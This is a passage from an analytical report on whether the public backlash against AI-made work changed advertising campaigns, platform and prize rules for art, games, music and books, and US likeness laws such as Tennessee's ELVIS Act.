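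The trailer drew the usual hostility, and within four days YouTube commenters were suggesting that its makers deserved "fire or worse", in the words of More About Advertising's *MAA Ad of the Week* (2026). In October, Foley (2026) asked in *Fanta's AI slop Halloween advert is a real horror show* whether it was even worse than the Coca-Cola Christmas film. Coca-Cola continued the campaign and by the start of November had taken it to India, with augmented-reality games on Snapchat, according to a company release in Business Standard's *Ghostface Gets Fizzy* (2026).

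Coca-Cola boasted of AI in a headline for its 2025 Christmas launch. A year later, Fanta avoided the term "AI" in its launch announcement, writing instead of "Human Creativity, Amplified by Technology" and calling GRAiL a "cutting-edge entertainment studio".

By the tests set out at the start, the disappearance of the AI Christmas film counts as "no shown effect". Coca-Cola's announcement did not link it to the complaints, a year had passed since the last outcry, and several other explanations fit. If a Coca-Cola executive said on the record that the complaints had decided the matter, it would become a prominent direct effect. Even then the lesson would be narrow, because Coca-Cola was running an AI-made horror trailer three months before Christmas.

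### How many people disliked the Coca-Cola films?

Coca-Cola's executives kept saying that their critics were a noisy minority. Figures from three outside companies bear on this claim, but at first they seem to contradict one another.

| Company | What it looked at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| System1 | Emotions of viewers who watched the 2024 film without being told about AI | 5.9 out of 6 stars; 3% felt contempt |
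| iSpot | Comments on the campaign, sorted by tone | 65% positive, 8% negative |
| CARMA | Conversations before and after the 2025 launch, sorted by tone | Positive fell from 23.8% to 10.2%; negative went from 31.4% to 32% |

System1 and iSpot sell advertisement testing, and CARMA sells media monitoring. All three gain when advertisers believe their kind of measurement matters, and a famous controversy is good publicity for them. This doesn't mean their numbers are wrong, but it is a reason to check what each company counted.

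System1 shows people an advertisement, asks what they felt and turns the answers into a star rating. Viewers of the film most often said they felt excited or uplifted. Contempt was the only negative emotion they reported, and one of the few who felt it said the film looked AI-generated. Small print near the beginning mentioned AI, but MediaPost notes that it was easy to miss. The test was therefore similar to the hidden-authorship experiments, and it had the same result.

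The AI remake's score of 5.9 stars can't show that AI improved the film. The 1995 original had also scored 5.9 a year earlier, and both scores are so close to the top of the six-star scale that there is hardly any room for a difference. Coca-Cola has shown the original every Christmas for decades, so some viewers may not have realised they were watching a remake. The song and the lorries probably account for much of the score.

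iSpot's percentages concern comments, so they depend on who was commenting and what about. A remark in praise of the song is positive whatever its author thinks of AI. The contrast with the YouTube thread, where most comments were hostile, shows how much the answer changes with the place where somebody goes to collect it.

Marketing-Interactive's *Coca-Cola's 2025 AI-driven holiday ad draws mixed reactions* (2025) reported CARMA figures in which the negative share of conversation barely moved after the launch, staying at about 32%, while the positive share fell by more than half. The share that was neither positive nor negative must therefore have grown from about 45% to 58%. CARMA counted only people who had chosen to talk, and the percentages don't show how many conversations there were. If many more people were talking about Coca-Cola after the launch, a steady 32% would mean many more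 complaints.

These results are broadly compatible, since people who see the film in an advertising break mostly enjoy it, while people who encounter it as a news story about AI mostly don't. System1's marketing chief, Vanessa Chin, told MediaPost that coverage can also affect how people watch the advertisements, because viewers who have heard that AI advertisements are inauthentic start to watch them with suspicion. This is what one would expect from the label penalty in the experiments.

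None of the three measured sales, which is what Coca-Cola cares about. ElDessouky spoke of good business results without giving figures. Around the launch of the 2025 film, the company reported that third-quarter revenue had grown 5% to $12.5 billion. A single Christmas film would hardly have a visible effect on revenue that large, but its makers would surely have been less keen to make a second if the first had driven away many customers.

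System1 advised other advertisers to keep AI low-key, since its viewers had not noticed it. Forrester's *Coca-Cola’s AI-Generated Holiday Ads Approach A Creative Tipping Point* used the same 5.9 score but warned against doing so. Forrester argued that few brands have a century of Christmas goodwill to make up for an odd-looking face, and that advertisers who start leaving out information will further erode trust. New York law now limits that choice by requiring advertisers to disclose AI-made people.

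### Which advertisers gave way?

McDonald's in the Netherlands gave in to criticism fastest. On 6 December 2025 it published an AI-made Christmas film showing a series of holiday mishaps, with a song calling it the most terrible time of the year. The proposed remedy was to hide in a McDonald's until January. Viewers found both the pictures and the sentiment horrible, and the company removed the film on 9 December.

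The company's explanation was only partly about AI. It said that it had meant to show the stressful side of the holidays, and had learnt from the reaction that many of its guests saw this as the most wonderful time of the year. It also called the episode a lesson as it explored how to use AI effectively, which was not a promise to stop using it. The removal was still clearly a direct effect of the outcry, since it came within three days and the company cited the reaction. But it is difficult to say how much of that reaction a filmed version of the same grim joke would have provoked. With real actors, the regional advertisement would probably have annoyed some Dutch customers without reaching the foreign press.

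Google's "Dear Sydney", an advertisement for its Gemini chatbot that ran during the Paris Olympics in the summer of 2024, also had an unpopular message, although the film was not made with AI. In it, a father asks Gemini to help his young daughter write a fan letter to the American hurdler Sydney McLaughlin-Levrone. Critics asked why anybody would want a machine to write a child's fan letter. This was a clear origin-based objection, because nobody was complaining about how the letter read. Google said that the film had tested well beforehand, but that it would phase it out of its Olympic advertising because of the feedback. By the company's own account, the outcry directly changed its advertising, and the case is also a reason to be cautious about relying on advance tests.

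Several other companies withdrew little or nothing in response to criticism. In June 2024 Toys R Us showed a short film about its founder's boyhood, made largely with OpenAI's video generator Sora, and stood by it despite much mockery. In the summer of 2025 the fashion company Guess ran an advertisement in American *Vogue* with an AI-made model, and readers objected that it competed with human models and presented yet another impossible body. Guess is a poor test of willingness to withdraw an advertisement, because a printed magazine can't be recalled. That December the fashion house Valentino promoted a handbag with a surreal AI-made video, which commenters called cheap. In 2026 people suspected Dior of using AI too.

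The number of angry people does not seem to decide whether a company withdraws an advertisement, since Coca-Cola angered far more people than McDonald's Netherlands did and kept its film. Both withdrawn films had a story that people could dislike regardless of how the film was made, which gave the company something to apologise for. Both were also easy to drop, because one was made for a single country and the other was one item in a long Olympic schedule. Test audiences loved Coca-Cola's 2024 film, its central idea was thirty years old, and the company had an executive whose job was to promote AI. With so few cases this is only a plausible pattern, but it suggests that an outcry over AI is most likely to get an advertisement withdrawn when people also object to it for another reason.

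The luxury brands are the more surprising holdouts. They charge high prices partly because skilled people make their goods by hand, so an objection to how something was made ought to hurt them more than it hurts a soft drink brand. It may have hurt them in ways that don't show in anything they publish, or the people who comment on a handbag video may seldom buy the handbag.

### Do people click less on AI-made advertisements?

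Famous film advertisements are a tiny and unusual part of advertising. Most advertisements are small pictures with a headline, and advertisers track their click-through rate, the share of viewers who click. These advertisements rarely provoke angry articles, so they are a good place to look for dislike of AI in people's behaviour.

The best evidence comes from Taboola, a company that places such advertisements beneath articles on news websites. Researchers searched its records for cases in which AI-made and human-made pictures had run as alternatives to each other in the ordinary course of business. They did this because advertisers who use AI may differ from those who don't. For example, they might sell different things or write better headlines. The researchers found 1,186 such cases, containing 4,633 advertisements, or about four in each. A difference in clicks within one of these groups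 is much more likely to come from the picture than a difference between unrelated campaigns.

Averaged over the groups, there was no difference. People clicked on AI-made pictures about as often as on human-made ones.

The researchers then separated the AI-made pictures by whether they looked AI-made. Those that did not drew more clicks than the human-made pictures, while the rest had no such advantage. This suggests that public distaste will not keep AI out of advertising, because people react against pictures they recognise as AI-made, and advertisers can avoid that recognition with a little more care.

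The extra clicks may reflect quality more than successful concealment, because convincing pictures are usually also better composed. Clicks also don't show that people liked an advertisement, let alone bought the product, since people click on things that puzzle or alarm them. Another limit is that the pictures came from 2023 models, which often produced a waxy, overlit look that is easy to spot.

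If an AI-made picture loses nothing until somebody recognises it as AI-made, better generators should improve the average result because fewer pictures will be recognised. Later measurements point that way, but they are much weaker evidence because they come mostly from advertisers and testing companies. One is System1's score of 5.9. Another comes from ElDessouky's account of the 2025 film, which was made with Sora, Google's Veo 3 and Luma AI. Coca-Cola says the film scored as well as anything it has ever tested. Both measurements concern a famous brand with a famous song, and neither covers clicks.

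But when System1 tested "Dear Sydney" again in 2025, its score had dropped from 4.4 to 3.7, which Chin took as a sign that the appeal of AI fades faster than that of a traditional campaign. One film is weak evidence for that. Viewers had had a year to hear that the advertisement had embarrassed Google, and the Olympics were no longer on. The film also advertised Gemini but did not use it to make the images, so the drop is better evidence about an AI company's sales pitch than about AI-made advertising.

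Labels would change advertisers' incentives, since a field study found that telling people AI made an advertisement can reduce clicks. But the Taboola pictures were unlabelled, so people judged them only by how they looked, and most online advertisements still appear without labels.

### How common is AI in advertising, and who promises to avoid it?

Advertisers adopted generative AI quickly during the outcry. Trade groups estimated that advertisers used it to create or enhance 30% of digital advertisements in 2025, and expected the share to approach 40% in 2026, according to Pulse's *Faster, Cheaper, AI-Made* (2025). True Future Media's *Coca-Cola’s 2025 AI Holiday Ad* (2025) gives similar figures, with the online-advertising trade body IAB among its sources, but only for digital video advertisements. The figures probably do cover only video, because Pulse's examples are social videos and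 spots on internet-connected televisions.

These numbers are rough. "Enhance" can mean anything from generating a whole film to tidying up a background. The 2026 figure is a forecast made in 2025, before the McDonald's film. Trade groups also have an interest in making a new technique sound inevitable. Still, even if the true share were half as large, the few advertisements that caused an outcry would be a very small part of it.

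Cost savings explain most of the growth. Jeff Sherman, who runs a marketing agency, told MediaPost that a large holiday production can cost $1 million to $3 million and that generative AI can cut this by 60% to 70%. The time saved may matter as much. Coca-Cola's marketing chief, Manolo Arroyo, told the *Wall Street Journal* that work which used to begin a year ahead now took about a month. AI also made it easy to vary a film. In 2024 Coca-Cola made versions for twelve cities, so viewers in Los Angeles saw the lorry pass a sign for their city.

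In February 2026, three months after the second outcry, AI News' *Coca-Cola turns to AI marketing as price-led growth slows* (2026) reported that Coca-Cola was using more AI to produce its marketing. The company had relied on price increases for years and now needed to persuade people to buy. A company in that position will not give up a cheaper way to make advertisements because of online criticism once a year.

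Some brands have instead made a selling point of not using AI-generated people. Dove, the soap brand, promised in April 2024 never to use AI-made images in place of real women in its advertisements. Aerie, an American underwear and clothing brand, promised in October 2025 to use no AI-generated bodies or people. Neither brand had to change much, because Dove had built its advertising on "real beauty" since 2004 and Aerie had stopped retouching its models in 2014. Public dislike of AI gave these older commitments new value. Both promises cover only people, so the brands can still use AI for backgrounds, scripts and everything else.

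Levi's also ran a handmade advertisement for Christmas 2026, a claymation film in which animators moved clay figures by hand between frames. Karlovitch (2026), in *Levi’s claymation holiday campaign celebrates handmade craft amid AI bloat*, reports that it followed a back-to-school campaign that, according to chief executive Michelle Gass, had failed to bring in the expected demand. So Levi's had a reason to try something different whether or not people were tired of AI.

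This fashion for the handmade may not be a response to AI. Crawford groups Coca-Cola's live-action film with the chocolate maker Hershey's new products, which revive childhood flavours and familiar characters, and links both to a growing backlash to AI slop. But confectioners were selling nostalgia at Christmas long before AI slop existed. The article's evidence about consumers comes from Spate, a company that analyses searches on Google, TikTok and Instagram. Spate rated "AI slop" as having "low popularity", below "craft night" and "hand pulled noodles". People may be searching for craft nights because they are fed up with AI, or simply because they want to do crafts.

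### How far do the effects reach?

The outcry has directly changed what advertisers do, but only in individual campaigns. It led an advertiser in the Netherlands to take an ad off the air, Google to drop another from its Olympic schedule, and Coca-Cola to replace AI-made people with animals. None of these companies renounced AI. Coca-Cola's return to live action would be the most important change, but the evidence for it is the weakest.

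Advertisers seem to have learnt where AI is most likely to offend. The ads that got them into trouble were about Christmas, a child's letter to her hero, and women's bodies, subjects on which people want to believe that somebody meant what the ad says. AI ads featuring horror, fantasy or animals cause less trouble. Fanta's trailer annoyed people on YouTube, but More About Advertising made it a joke of the week, and its makers kept it running. If this pattern holds, the backlash will affect which subjects advertisers use AI for much more than how much AI they use overall.

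The outcry must have deterred some advertisers without anyone noticing, particularly smaller brands. Sherman thought that a company without Coca-Cola's goodwill could do itself lasting damage by trying the same thing. But saving a million dollars on a film also matters most to smaller companies, and the estimated growth in AI-made advertising suggests that for most of them the saving outweighs the risk.

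Advertisers can also keep using AI to save money and stop mentioning it, as the wording of the Fanta launch suggests Coca-Cola has begun to do. Fewer outcries over the next few years would therefore be poor evidence that advertisers had listened to their critics.

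## Did protests change the rules for art, games, music and books?

An outcry over an advertisement can at best get that advertisement withdrawn. Gatekeepers (the shops, platforms, publishers, festivals and prizes that decide which works reach an audience) can do more, because their rules apply to everyone who submits work. Since 2022 protesters have demanded such rules for pictures, games, music and books. They have often won some concession, but the amount of AI-made work has fallen much less often.

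### Why protesters go to the gatekeepers

Protesters know whom to address because a few companies control distribution. Most PC games reach players through Steam, and most self-published novels reach readers through Amazon.

Gatekeepers also depend on artists and sellers who can leave. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* compares two Chinese art sites that took opposite positions on AI. Artists became less active on Lofter after it launched an AI image generator, and more active on Graffiti Kingdom after it prohibited AI-made art. Activity on Lofter fell most among popular artists, artists who disliked AI and artists who also posted elsewhere. The researchers concluded that artists were reacting more to what each policy implied about the site's commitment to human work than to the tool or the enforcement. The craft marketplace Etsy may now be seeing a similar reaction.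 Foley (2026), in *Artists and creators are leaving Etsy in droves*, reported in November that sellers were posting illustrated farewells on social media over its new AI policy.

Finally, announcing a rule is easier than enforcing it. Adding a tick-box to an upload form takes a few days, but enforcement requires somebody to examine the works and decide how much AI is too much. Nexus Mods, a site where players share their own modifications to games, gave this as its reason for not banning generative AI. It is "pro-human creativity" but finds it "difficult to draw a clear boundary", according to *Nexus Mods is "pro-human creativity" but anti-banning generative AI* (Kerr, 2026).

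Gatekeepers have tended to ban AI-made work when they earn almost nothing from it, and to ask people to disclose it, without checking their answers, when they earn more.

### Pictures

When Jason Allen won the Colorado State Fair's digital art prize in August 2022, the fair's rules did not mention AI, Smithsonian magazine reported at the time. A year later, the fair required entrants to "disclose if art or artwork was created using an Artificial Intelligence Generator". Smithsonian's *Art Made With A.I. Won a State Fair Last Year* (2023) describes the new rule as a result of the controversy over Allen's win.

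The rule allows AI art and relies on entrants to disclose it. Allen called it a "discriminatory mark" and entered again, without reaching the top three. Artists had used AI to make 19 of the 55 digital entries that year, and one of those came third in the professional division. The share for 2022 is unknown because entrants didn't have to disclose AI use, but a year of angry publicity evidently hadn't deterred AI users. The Colorado State Fair (2026) still asks only for disclosure. Other contests are stricter. Opportunity Iowa's *Contest and Exhibition Guidelines* exclude art that is "purely AI-generated" or simply based on a text prompt, so somebody who repaints or combines AI images may still be able to enter.

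In December 2022, thousands of artists protested on the portfolio site ArtStation to demand that it remove AI pictures, according to 80 Level's *ArtStation Responds to the "No to AI-Generated Images" Protest*. Artnet News' *Independent Artists Are Fighting Back Against A.I. Image Generators* reports that moderators took down the protest images and users posted more, some with the words "Round Two, You're Not Listening".

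ArtStation refused to ban AI pictures but offered a "NoAI" tag that artists could attach to their own work to forbid its use in training AI. The tag was off by default. The company explained in *NoAI Tagging on Projects* (2022) that it didn't want to become a gatekeeper whose terms "stifle AI research and commercialization". In early 2023 it let visitors hide AI-made work, but the filter depended on labels, and sellers in its marketplace could choose whether to add them, according to ArtStation's *AI Filters* (2023). The protest had a direct effect, mostly on the use of artists' pictures for training. Artists had also asked for AI pictures to be removed.

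The rival site DeviantArt had already been more generous to users in November 2022, when it announced in *All Deviations Are Opted Out of AI Datasets* that all their work would carry a request not to train AI on it.

ArtStation took the same step almost four years after the protest. In August 2026 its owner, the games company Epic, sold it to KitBash, which makes 3D models for artists. The following month the site applied the NoAI tag to all work, old and new, and began blocking known AI crawlers, the programs that copy web pages in bulk. 80 Level's *ArtStation Will Block AI Crawlers From Scraping Artists' Work* reports that the company admitted its labels and filters hadn't stopped AI pictures from swamping the site. ArtStation still accepts AI pictures, and when an artist asked on X why it didn't ban them, it replied that it was working out how to handle "complex workflows". Creative Bloq's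 *ArtStation is finally taking action against AI art* fairly says this didn't answer the question. The company credited its users with the change. But they had been complaining since 2022, and the change came only after the sale, so their protests look like a contributing cause.

### Games

Valve, which runs Steam, introduced its AI disclosure rule in January 2024 as it relaxed its policy on AI. During 2023 it had rejected some games with AI-made art because it doubted that their developers held the rights to it. Under the new rule, it accepts most such games if the developer describes the AI use on a form, and shoppers see that description on the game's page.

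In its *Content Survey*, Valve asked developers to describe any art, code, sound or other content "created with the help of AI tools". Developers whose games generate material during play must also explain how they prevent illegal output, and Valve won't sell games that generate explicit sexual material this way. Its staff compare the survey answers with the game before release, and customers can report problems afterwards, but staff can seldom prove that a texture was AI-generated. 80 Level's *Steam Has Clarified Its Rules on the Use of AI* describes the enforcement as lacklustre, and Video Games Chronicle's *Valve has ‘significantly’ rewritten Steam’s rules* calls the disclosures voluntary in practice.

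In January 2026 Valve narrowed its rule on disclosing generative AI use. Developers no longer have to declare tools that only save them time, such as coding assistants, and the form now concerns content that "ships with your game and is consumed by players", according to Hitmarker's *Valve has relaxed its rules for disclosing generative AI use*. The pressure for this change came largely from opponents of disclosure. Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic, had argued publicly that AI disclosure makes no sense, and 80 Level interprets the change as a response to the row that followed.

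The share of new games that disclose AI has grown every year. For *Three years of AI on Steam*, the blogger fragwyz checked the pages of all 53,597 games released between July 2023 and July 2026. About 1% of the 2023 games disclose AI, and those disclosures were all added later because the form didn't exist yet. The share was about 7% in February 2024 and roughly one in three by the middle of 2026. The analysts Totally Human put it at about 20% for the first half of 2025, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Steam games disclosing generative AI use ‘are up 800%’ this year* (2025). They also counted nearly 8,000 games with disclosures across the whole Steam library. Later reports sometimes say all of these were released in those six months, which can't be right if the share was 20%, because even in 2026 Steam was adding fewer than 2,000 games a month. At the June 2026 Next Fest, where developers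 show demos of coming games, 1,704 of about 8,700 titles (19.5%) carried a disclosure, according to TechWorld BD's *Nearly One in Five Steam Next Fest Demos* (2026). That is well below the share for new releases, perhaps because developers who prepare a demo months ahead are more careful.

Games with an AI disclosure sell less well than you would expect from how many there are. By fragwyz's estimate, they made up 10% to 27% of sales in late 2025 and 2026, depending on one or two hits. They reached 100 reviews, or around 3,000 sales, only about 55% as often as games without a disclosure. Valve doesn't publish sales, so fragwyz estimated them roughly from the number of reviews. The gap could come from buyers avoiding the label, but it could just as easily come from the many hasty games by half-hearted developers, who like AI art because it is cheap.

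A good deal of AI use also went undisclosed, at least for a while. Among the AI-flagged games that earned significant money, 22% added the disclosure after release, in one case 20 months after. Many did so around the January 2026 rewrite of the rules, apparently because developers reread them then. These counts exclude games whose developers never disclosed their AI use.

Developers have some reason to stay quiet about using AI. Crystal Dynamics, the studio behind the new *Tomb Raider* remake, disclosed AI use on Steam in 2026 and, after an outcry, said the finished game would be human-crafted. *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI* points out that the studio did not have to declare anything. The Belgian studio Larian faced a similar outcry when it discussed using AI tools in early work on its next game, *Divinity*. It then ruled them out even for concept art, according to PCGamesN.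 This is a rare case in which players directly made a company give up a use of AI that they would never have seen.

The Indie Game Awards, a small prize, went furthest. Its rules exclude games made with generative AI. In December 2025 it named *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, a French role-playing game, game of the year and best debut, then withdrew both prizes within days. The studio, Sandfall Interactive, had said when it entered that it had used no generative AI, but then confirmed that it had. The AI images were a few textures that Sandfall called placeholders and had replaced soon after the game came out. The organisers gave the prizes to the next games on their list. The much bigger Game Awards, which had given *Clair Obscur* nine prizes a week earlier, did not withdraw them. Sandfall had already sold millions of copies, so losing the two prizes did it little harm, but a studio with no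 other prizes would have more to lose by wrongly declaring that it had used no AI.

### Music

In the summer of 2025, a rock band called The Velvet Sundown passed a million monthly listeners on Spotify, although nobody could find any trace of its members. Its Spotify page eventually described it as a synthetic project made with the support of AI. People were angry with the makers and with Spotify, which had recommended the songs without saying they were made with AI.

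That September, Spotify announced a ban on unauthorised copies of singers' voices, a filter for spam uploads, and support for an industry format in which artists and labels can state whether they used AI for vocals, instruments or production. The statement is voluntary, so another act like the Velvet Sundown could leave it blank. The affair probably encouraged Spotify to support disclosure, but it was at most a contributing cause of the new rules, because record companies had been demanding action on cloned voices and spam for much longer.

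The French streaming service Deezer had its detection software running by January 2025, before the band released anything, so it can't have been responding to the band. The software looks for traces that generators such as Suno and Udio leave in the sound, so Deezer can identify AI music without having to ask anyone. Deezer labels albums that contain fully AI-generated tracks and keeps those tracks out of its recommendations and edited playlists, but people can still upload, search for and play them. By the end of 2026, users should also be able to filter them out of search results, according to Wendel (2026) in the Deezer press release *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. These measures don't apply to songs in which a person used AI for only part of the work.

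Uploads of AI-generated music to Deezer have grown about ninefold under these rules. The figures below are Deezer's own, as reported by WIPO (the UN intellectual property agency), Wendel, and two Music In Africa articles, *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* and *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply*.

| Date | Fully AI-generated tracks a day | Share of daily uploads |
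|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | not given |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% |
| April 2026 | about 75,000 | 44% |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days |

Few people listen to fully AI-generated music on Deezer. It accounted for about 0.5% of streams in late 2025 and between 1% and 3% in 2026. Deezer found that up to 85% of the 2025 streams were fraudulent, meaning that somebody had set software to play the tracks repeatedly. If that proportion still holds, genuine listening to these tracks makes up less than 0.5% of all streams. Deezer doesn't recommend the tracks, which lowers their share, and the true share would be higher if its software misses any generators.

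The fraud explains the rule better than the outcry does. Streaming services pay royalties out of a fixed pool, so every payment to a fraudster leaves less for musicians and their labels, as WIPO explains. In July 2026 Deezer said it would go further and delete tracks linked to fraud or unplayed for months (Belfiore, 2026, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*). Unplayed music also costs money to store.

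Even so, AI-made tracks have got into many people's collections. In a 2026 survey that Deezer commissioned, 74% of people who use streaming services thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Yet of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer that October, nearly 57% brought a playlist with at least one such track. The two groups are different, and one track in a library of thousands was enough to count. But a listener who objects to AI music on principle would probably want to know about even one track, and 80% of the people surveyed wanted AI music to be labelled.

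On 13 January 2026 Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from musicians, announced a ban on music "generated wholly or in substantial part by AI" and on using AI to impersonate other artists or styles. Musicians may still use AI for minor help, such as cleaning up a recording, according to Ars Technica's *Bandcamp bans purely AI-generated music from its platform* (2026), though the announcement didn't define "substantial". According to CDM, Bandcamp wanted fans to "have confidence that the music they find on Bandcamp was created by humans". No other large platform has come as close to writing into its rules the objection to work because AI made it.

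No particular outcry set off Bandcamp's ban on AI music. RouteNote's *Bandcamp puts human artists first as it clamps down on AI music* places it after a year of events that included The Velvet Sundown's success and a reported $3 million record deal for Xania Monet, another AI act. Bandcamp also had little to lose, because its customers pay to support musicians and promising them human-made music is good advertising. It relies on those customers to help enforce the ban by reporting music that sounds AI-made, which Side-Line's *Bandcamp bans AI music uploads with new generative AI policy* calls "policing by suspicion". The announcement contained no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much AI music the site had or how much is left.

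### Books

Since September 2023, Amazon has required self-publishing authors to tell it when a book contains AI-generated text, images or translations, even if they edited them heavily afterwards. They don't have to report using AI only to edit or think of ideas. Amazon doesn't share these disclosures with shoppers. It also limits how many new titles an account can publish in a day, which slows the most prolific publishers but hardly anyone else.

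Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, measured what then sold. The 14,419 self-published novels they studied came out between January 2023 and March 2026 and were mostly romance, fantasy and crime. They ran the full text of each through Pangram, an AI-detection program, and counted a novel as having substantial AI text if Pangram flagged more than a quarter of its passages. Some of the novelists may have told Amazon they used AI, but none of the novels included a notice to readers.

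| | Share of novels | Share of copies sold at launch |
|---|---|---|
| No AI text detected | 62.9% | 71.7% |
| Some AI text, up to a quarter | 17.1% | 16.2% |
| Substantial AI text | 20.0% | 12.1% |

On average, then, novels with a lot of AI text sell worse than others, but the averages cover more than three years, and the AI share rose throughout. By the second quarter of 2026, novels with substantial AI text made up about 20% of sales, up from almost none in early 2023. Among novels newly entering the top 25 of their genre, their share was 31%. The most successful of them earned $643,000 in a year from about 80,000 copies.

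Chakrabarty and colleagues also argue that the flood has cut what other authors earn. The number of novels selling in a given quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew about ninefold, but this is weak evidence because the sample contains no book from before 2023, and a collection that starts from nothing grows very fast while its older titles fade. A better comparison looks at each novel's first 90 days, when novels without any AI text earned less in 2025 than in 2023 in seven of eight genres. The exception was fantasy and horror, where AI arrived latest and these novels' revenue per book rose 35%. The pattern fits the argument, but genres also rise and fall for other reasons, and eight genres is a small sample.

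Detection errors are unlikely to explain the main result. In testing, Pangram wrongly flagged 0.04% of human-written texts, and one wrongly flagged passage can't bring a novel above a quarter AI text. The group with a little AI text is less certain, because a single such error can put a novel in it.

Traditional publishers read what they buy and have more of a reputation to protect. In 2026 Hachette, one of the five biggest, cancelled the horror novel *Shy Girl* after an independent analysis found that AI had generated most of it. Readers had already been making that accusation online. The book's author denied using AI and said that somebody hired to edit an earlier, self-published version had done so. The cancellation is a direct effect of the backlash, but a big publisher's name gives little protection against AI-written books, since Hachette had acquired this one without noticing. "Coral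 Hart", a pseudonymous romance writer whom Chakrabarty and colleagues mention, had no editor to stop the books and reportedly released more than 200 novels in one year under 21 names, selling about 50,000 copies.

In January 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, began licensing a "Human Authored" mark for book covers. Authors declare that a person wrote the text, though the Guild allows minor uses of AI such as spell-checking. The Guild takes authors at their word but can use trademark law against those who lie. The mark could work if readers came to look for it, but sales of undeclared AI novels suggest that many don't ask whether a person wrote the book.

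### The Oscars and the Grammys

The biggest prizes now require some human contribution. In June 2023 the Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys, ruled that "only human creators are eligible". A song made partly with AI can still win if the human contribution is meaningful. The rule came two months after the fake Drake song, but the academy revises its rules around then every year, so the timing is weak evidence that the song prompted the change.

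In April 2025 the American film academy decided that AI tools "neither help nor harm the chances" of an Oscar nomination, and that voters should consider how central a person was to the work. A year later it limited acting nominations to roles "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent" and required that a person write any nominated screenplay. The academy may ask filmmakers for details. The change followed the outcry over the synthetic performer Tilly Norwood, though the unions had already wanted it. No AI performer had come close to a nomination, so the academy gave up nothing by adopting the rule. Filmmakers can still use AI for everything else, from sets to sound. Festivals have been more willing to experiment, and in June 2024 Tribeca in New York screened short films that directors had made with OpenAI's Sora.

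### Who pays when the accusation is wrong?

Enforcing rules against AI-made work requires detecting it, and people are bad at that. Dibia cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants distinguished AI-written personal profiles from human ones with 50% to 52% accuracy, about the same as guessing. In another experiment, training raised accuracy only to about 55%. Authors accused by name are associated with the accusation even if it is false.

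The illustrator Ben Moran was an early victim of rules against AI art. r/Art, a Reddit forum with millions of members, had banned AI art to protect artists like Moran. In December 2022 its moderators banned Moran for posting a digital painting that they took for AI work, because its style resembled the art that image generators had learnt to copy. Moran offered to show the working files, but a moderator answered that Moran should find another style, because nobody would believe that the picture was human-made.

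Detection software makes fewer mistakes than people do, but a shop would use it on many works. Publishers and authors registered about 4.17 million titles in the United States in 2025. If people had written all of them and a program with Pangram's error rate checked each one once, it would wrongly flag nearly 1,700 as AI-generated.

The accused then have to prove that they didn't use AI. Painters can show layers and sketches, and novelists can show drafts, if they kept them, but a generator can also produce plausible sketches and drafts. The harm from a false accusation depends on the penalty. A wrongly suspected developer on Steam gets some unpleasant reviews, while a musician on Bandcamp, which reserves the right to remove music on suspicion, can lose their shop.

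## Did outrage over cloned voices and faces produce new laws?

Spotify can delete a song that copies a singer's voice, but its rule applies only on Spotify. A singer who wants damages, or the copy removed from every other site, needs a law. Since 2023, Tennessee and California have passed laws on digital replicas, which are AI-made copies of a real person's voice or appearance, and the US Congress has considered several versions of a national law. All of these came after famous cloning episodes, but some had been drafted before those episodes, so not all of them began as responses.

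### What the law covered before AI

A likeness right is a legal right to control the commercial use of one's name, face or voice. Americans call it the right of publicity, and it varies from state to state because it comes from state laws and court decisions. It mostly concerned advertising and merchandise. In the 1980s, Ford's advertising agency asked Bette Midler to sing in a car commercial. She refused, so the agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. A federal appeals court ruled in 1988 that Midler could sue, although the commercial contained no recording of her.

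Midler's case would have been much weaker if the agency had put the imitation on an album. Courts gave songs, films and books wide protection as free speech. American copyright law covers a particular recording but not the voice on it, and it expressly allows a recording that merely imitates another.

Some legislators began to close this gap before generative AI reached the public. In 2020, after years of lobbying by the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, New York gave the heirs of dead performers a right against digital replicas in scripted films and similar works. Film studios could already recreate dead actors with expensive visual effects, so the union saw the risk before any AI scandal.

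### "Heart on My Sleeve" and the ELVIS Act

The fake Drake and Weeknd song of April 2023 drew hundreds of thousands of listeners before streaming services removed it, according to Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026). Universal Music Group, which releases both singers' records, had asked the services to act. YouTube said it removed the song because of an unauthorised sample, which listeners believed was the spoken tag that the producer Metro Boomin puts on records. Without that sample, Universal would have had no obvious copyright claim, because nobody owns the copyright in a voice.

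In January 2024 Tennessee's governor, Bill Lee, announced a bill to deal with cloned voices and faces. Both chambers passed it unanimously, and Lee signed it that March. The Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security Act, or ELVIS Act, took effect on 1 July 2024. It amended a 1984 state law that followed years of litigation over who controlled Elvis Presley's image after his death.

The 1984 law protected a person's name, photograph and likeness, mainly from use in advertising. The ELVIS Act added the voice, including simulated voices, and applies well beyond advertising. Anyone who publishes or performs a person's voice or likeness, knowing that the person did not authorise it, can now be liable, as can anyone who distributes software whose main purpose is to make unauthorised copies. Record companies can sue on behalf of artists they have under exclusive contract, which helps explain why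 the labels liked the bill. News, criticism, satire and parody are exempt to the extent that the First Amendment's free-speech protections cover them. Offenders can owe damages and any profits they made, and can face just under a year in jail.

The song probably contributed to this law by showing legislators a gap in copyright law nine months before the bill appeared. But the music industry had begun to organise before the song came out. In March 2023 record labels, unions and other groups launched the Human Artistry Campaign, and one of its founding principles was that using a performer's voice or likeness requires permission. The unanimous votes also suggest that a bill to protect singers might have passed in Tennessee, home to Nashville and Memphis, even without the song.

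### Scarlett Johansson and California's two laws

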